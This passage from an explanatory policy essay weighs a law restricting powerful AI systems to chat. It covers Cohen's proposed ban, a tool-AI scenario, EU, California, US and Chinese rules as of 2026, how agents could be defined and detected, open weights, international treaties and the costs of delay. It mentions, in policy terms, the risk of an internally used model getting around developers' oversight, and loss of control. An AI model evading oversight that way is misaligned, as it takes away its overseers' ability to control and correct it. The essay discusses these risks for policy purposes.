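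Regulators would have to decide which planners were capable enough to ban. Cohen and colleagues propose compulsory reporting and controls on production, and Cohen suggested training computation as a crude measure of capability. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects their actions to be no more competent than a person's. In 2024 he thought existing chatbots got most of their capability from imitation and that their reinforcement learning was weak. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so the exemption would probably cover fewer leading models now. He accepted that a ban would also cover harmless systems, because nobody yet knows how to tell them from dangerous ones.

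### The tool AI scenario

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, introduces two scenarios running to 2035 in *Two new AI futures mapped out*. In one, developers concentrate on powerful tools with limited agency, which assist people but don't act for them. The institute uses this scenario to explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from more autonomous AI, and doesn't present it as a forecast.

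Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, "at least for the near term", according to a passage a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute's launch announcement. The 13 people credited with interviews or feedback include researchers from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, but also Aguirre, who had published his own case for tool AI, so this preference is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The same reader had run a poll on an online forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would keep other options open, and that they might have answered very differently if asked about a permanent limit.

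### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California, the US federal government and China all have measures that affect the release of advanced AI, but none of the main ones limits a model to conversation.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code lists loss of control among the risks to assess, and limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce risk. Officials can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether a model below the threshold belongs in the same category, but the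 Act sets no maximum for either.

Most of these duties apply only if a developer puts the model on the European market. The Act's preamble says they shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The code goes further and asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

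The Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. This is the closest it comes to limiting autonomy, though it doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Aguirre also criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for doing little to stop companies elsewhere from developing dangerous systems.

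California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law covers some catastrophic harms that an AI causes without meaningful human supervision, but it doesn't specify how much supervision a developer must provide. It applies only to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. By Anthropic's figures, many of its recent models could fall below that threshold.

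A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing anyway, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month. The government used that power to control who could use the models and did not restrict the models' freedom to act.

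China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023. They require security assessments and registration for public services that could influence opinion, but exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They mostly cover what a service generates and set no separate limits for agents. In November 2026 China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

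Most of these rules therefore focus more on release than on internal use. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. It also calls for security that can stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

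### Writing a definition and catching violations

A law restricting AI to chat would need to define an agent. One standard textbook definition, which Osogami quotes, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, so it would include a thermostat. Mitchell and colleagues define agents as software that makes plans suited to the context in an unpredictable environment. That definition is better, but a court would struggle to decide whether a chatbot that looks up train times and suggests a route has made such a plan.

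Legislators could list specific things that powerful models may not do. For example, a model above a certain level of capability might be barred from running code, spending money, sending messages or controlling machines, but still be allowed to search the web. Companies would look for gaps in any list, but an inspector could check a product against it without knowing whether the model had goals.

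Inspectors could detect a large training run much more easily than an agent. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips running for months. Once trained, the model uses the same sort of computation whether it runs as an agent or a chatbot, so inspectors couldn't distinguish the two with a chip that measures computation. They would have to read the company's logs or rely on its staff to report violations. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment, which would help people trace what an agent had done. IDs would work well for companies that cooperate, but someone building an illegal agent would leave the ID out.

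Open weights are the hardest case, because anyone can turn a published model into an agent by running it in a loop. Aguirre would not exempt them, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Regulators would therefore judge an open model as an agent from the day of its release, even if its developer calls it a chatbot. A government could also ban the publication of models above a certain capability. Neither rule would recall the copies people already have, so the longer governments delay, the more capable the models that will be permanently beyond their control.

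### When only one country acts

If one country banned powerful agents, users could still connect to a foreign service or download foreign weights. Developers could move their work abroad, and Aguirre accepts that companies can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology this way. A large country still has some influence over foreign companies because it can refuse them access to its customers. The few countries that dominate the chip supply have more influence because they can attach conditions to every sale.

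Those countries would have to want such rules. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, says that people respond to any call for caution by warning that a rival will rush ahead. The United States and China say this about each other, and Europe can say it about both.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify three obstacles to a ban on research into more capable AI:

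- The world doesn't agree that AI is an existential threat.
- Governments and companies have strong reasons to want better AI, and these get stronger as people come to depend on it.
- Even if everyone agreed that the risk was too great, each party would still gain by continuing while the others stopped.

They add that the line between permitted and forbidden AI would be unclear. A ban on all machine learning, or even on programming languages, would be clearer but vastly more expensive. They also want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, which is a demanding goal. A rule meant to last a decade could succeed with a much less stable agreement.

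Past agreements give some grounds for hope. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

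These cases suggest that states keep such agreements more reliably when others can check on them. Large training runs, like nuclear programmes, are hard to hide because they need scarce equipment and large buildings that use a lot of power. Running a model that is already public is easier to hide, like biological weapons research, which a state can do in an ordinary laboratory. Major powers also found it fairly easy to give up chemical weapons because they had better weapons, but no government has a better substitute for AI agents.

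A government can force drug companies to run trials without getting their rivals abroad to agree. Aguirre regards drug and aviation regulators as imperfect but vital to their industries' success. A country could similarly require approval for powerful agents sold to its own hospitals and banks. That would protect people from many ordinary failures, but a catastrophe that started in another country could still reach them.

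Cappelen and colleagues think a ban could come about through careful reflection, as with the abolition of slavery, through persuasion by AI systems themselves, or through accidents. An accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have prevented it with a small change to the system. The incidents of summer 2026 met only the second condition, because they did little damage and the companies could fix their tests and monitoring.

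Others are trying to design an agreement before a worse accident happens. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a blueprint for the United States and China to slow AI development.

### What people would give up

Restrictions also cost money and lead to deaths that AI could have helped prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a chat-only rule delayed medical advances that would prevent 1 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that each year of delay led to 600,000 deaths. If the rule also cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, about as many as would die from 133 years of delay. But if it cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, 16 months of delay would cancel the benefit. Someone who also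 counts future generations would accept a much longer delay, and someone who agrees with Thorstad about the risk might accept almost none.

The loss in medicine could be smaller than the loss in software. A new drug typically takes about a decade to develop, and much of that time goes into patient trials, which an agent can't speed up much. Aguirre's rules would still allow narrow tools such as AlphaFold. He thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without building systems that combine all three of his properties. That is plausible for work that waits on patients or regulators anyway, but less so for long computing projects, where the person between the AI and the machine may be the main cause of delay.

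Some of the losses would also reduce safety. Under a chat-only rule without exceptions, defenders could use models such as Mythos Preview to repair software flaws only if a person carried out every step. The rule would also forbid monitors that automatically block other agents' harmful actions. A rule with exceptions would have to specify who qualifies, and companies that sell agents would probably apply.

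Regulators may also misjudge the harms of approving or delaying something. When a drug they approve kills people, the victims can be identified and newspapers report the deaths, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. An AI regulator would have the same reason to refuse approval too often, while developers are tempted to go ahead when they shouldn't.
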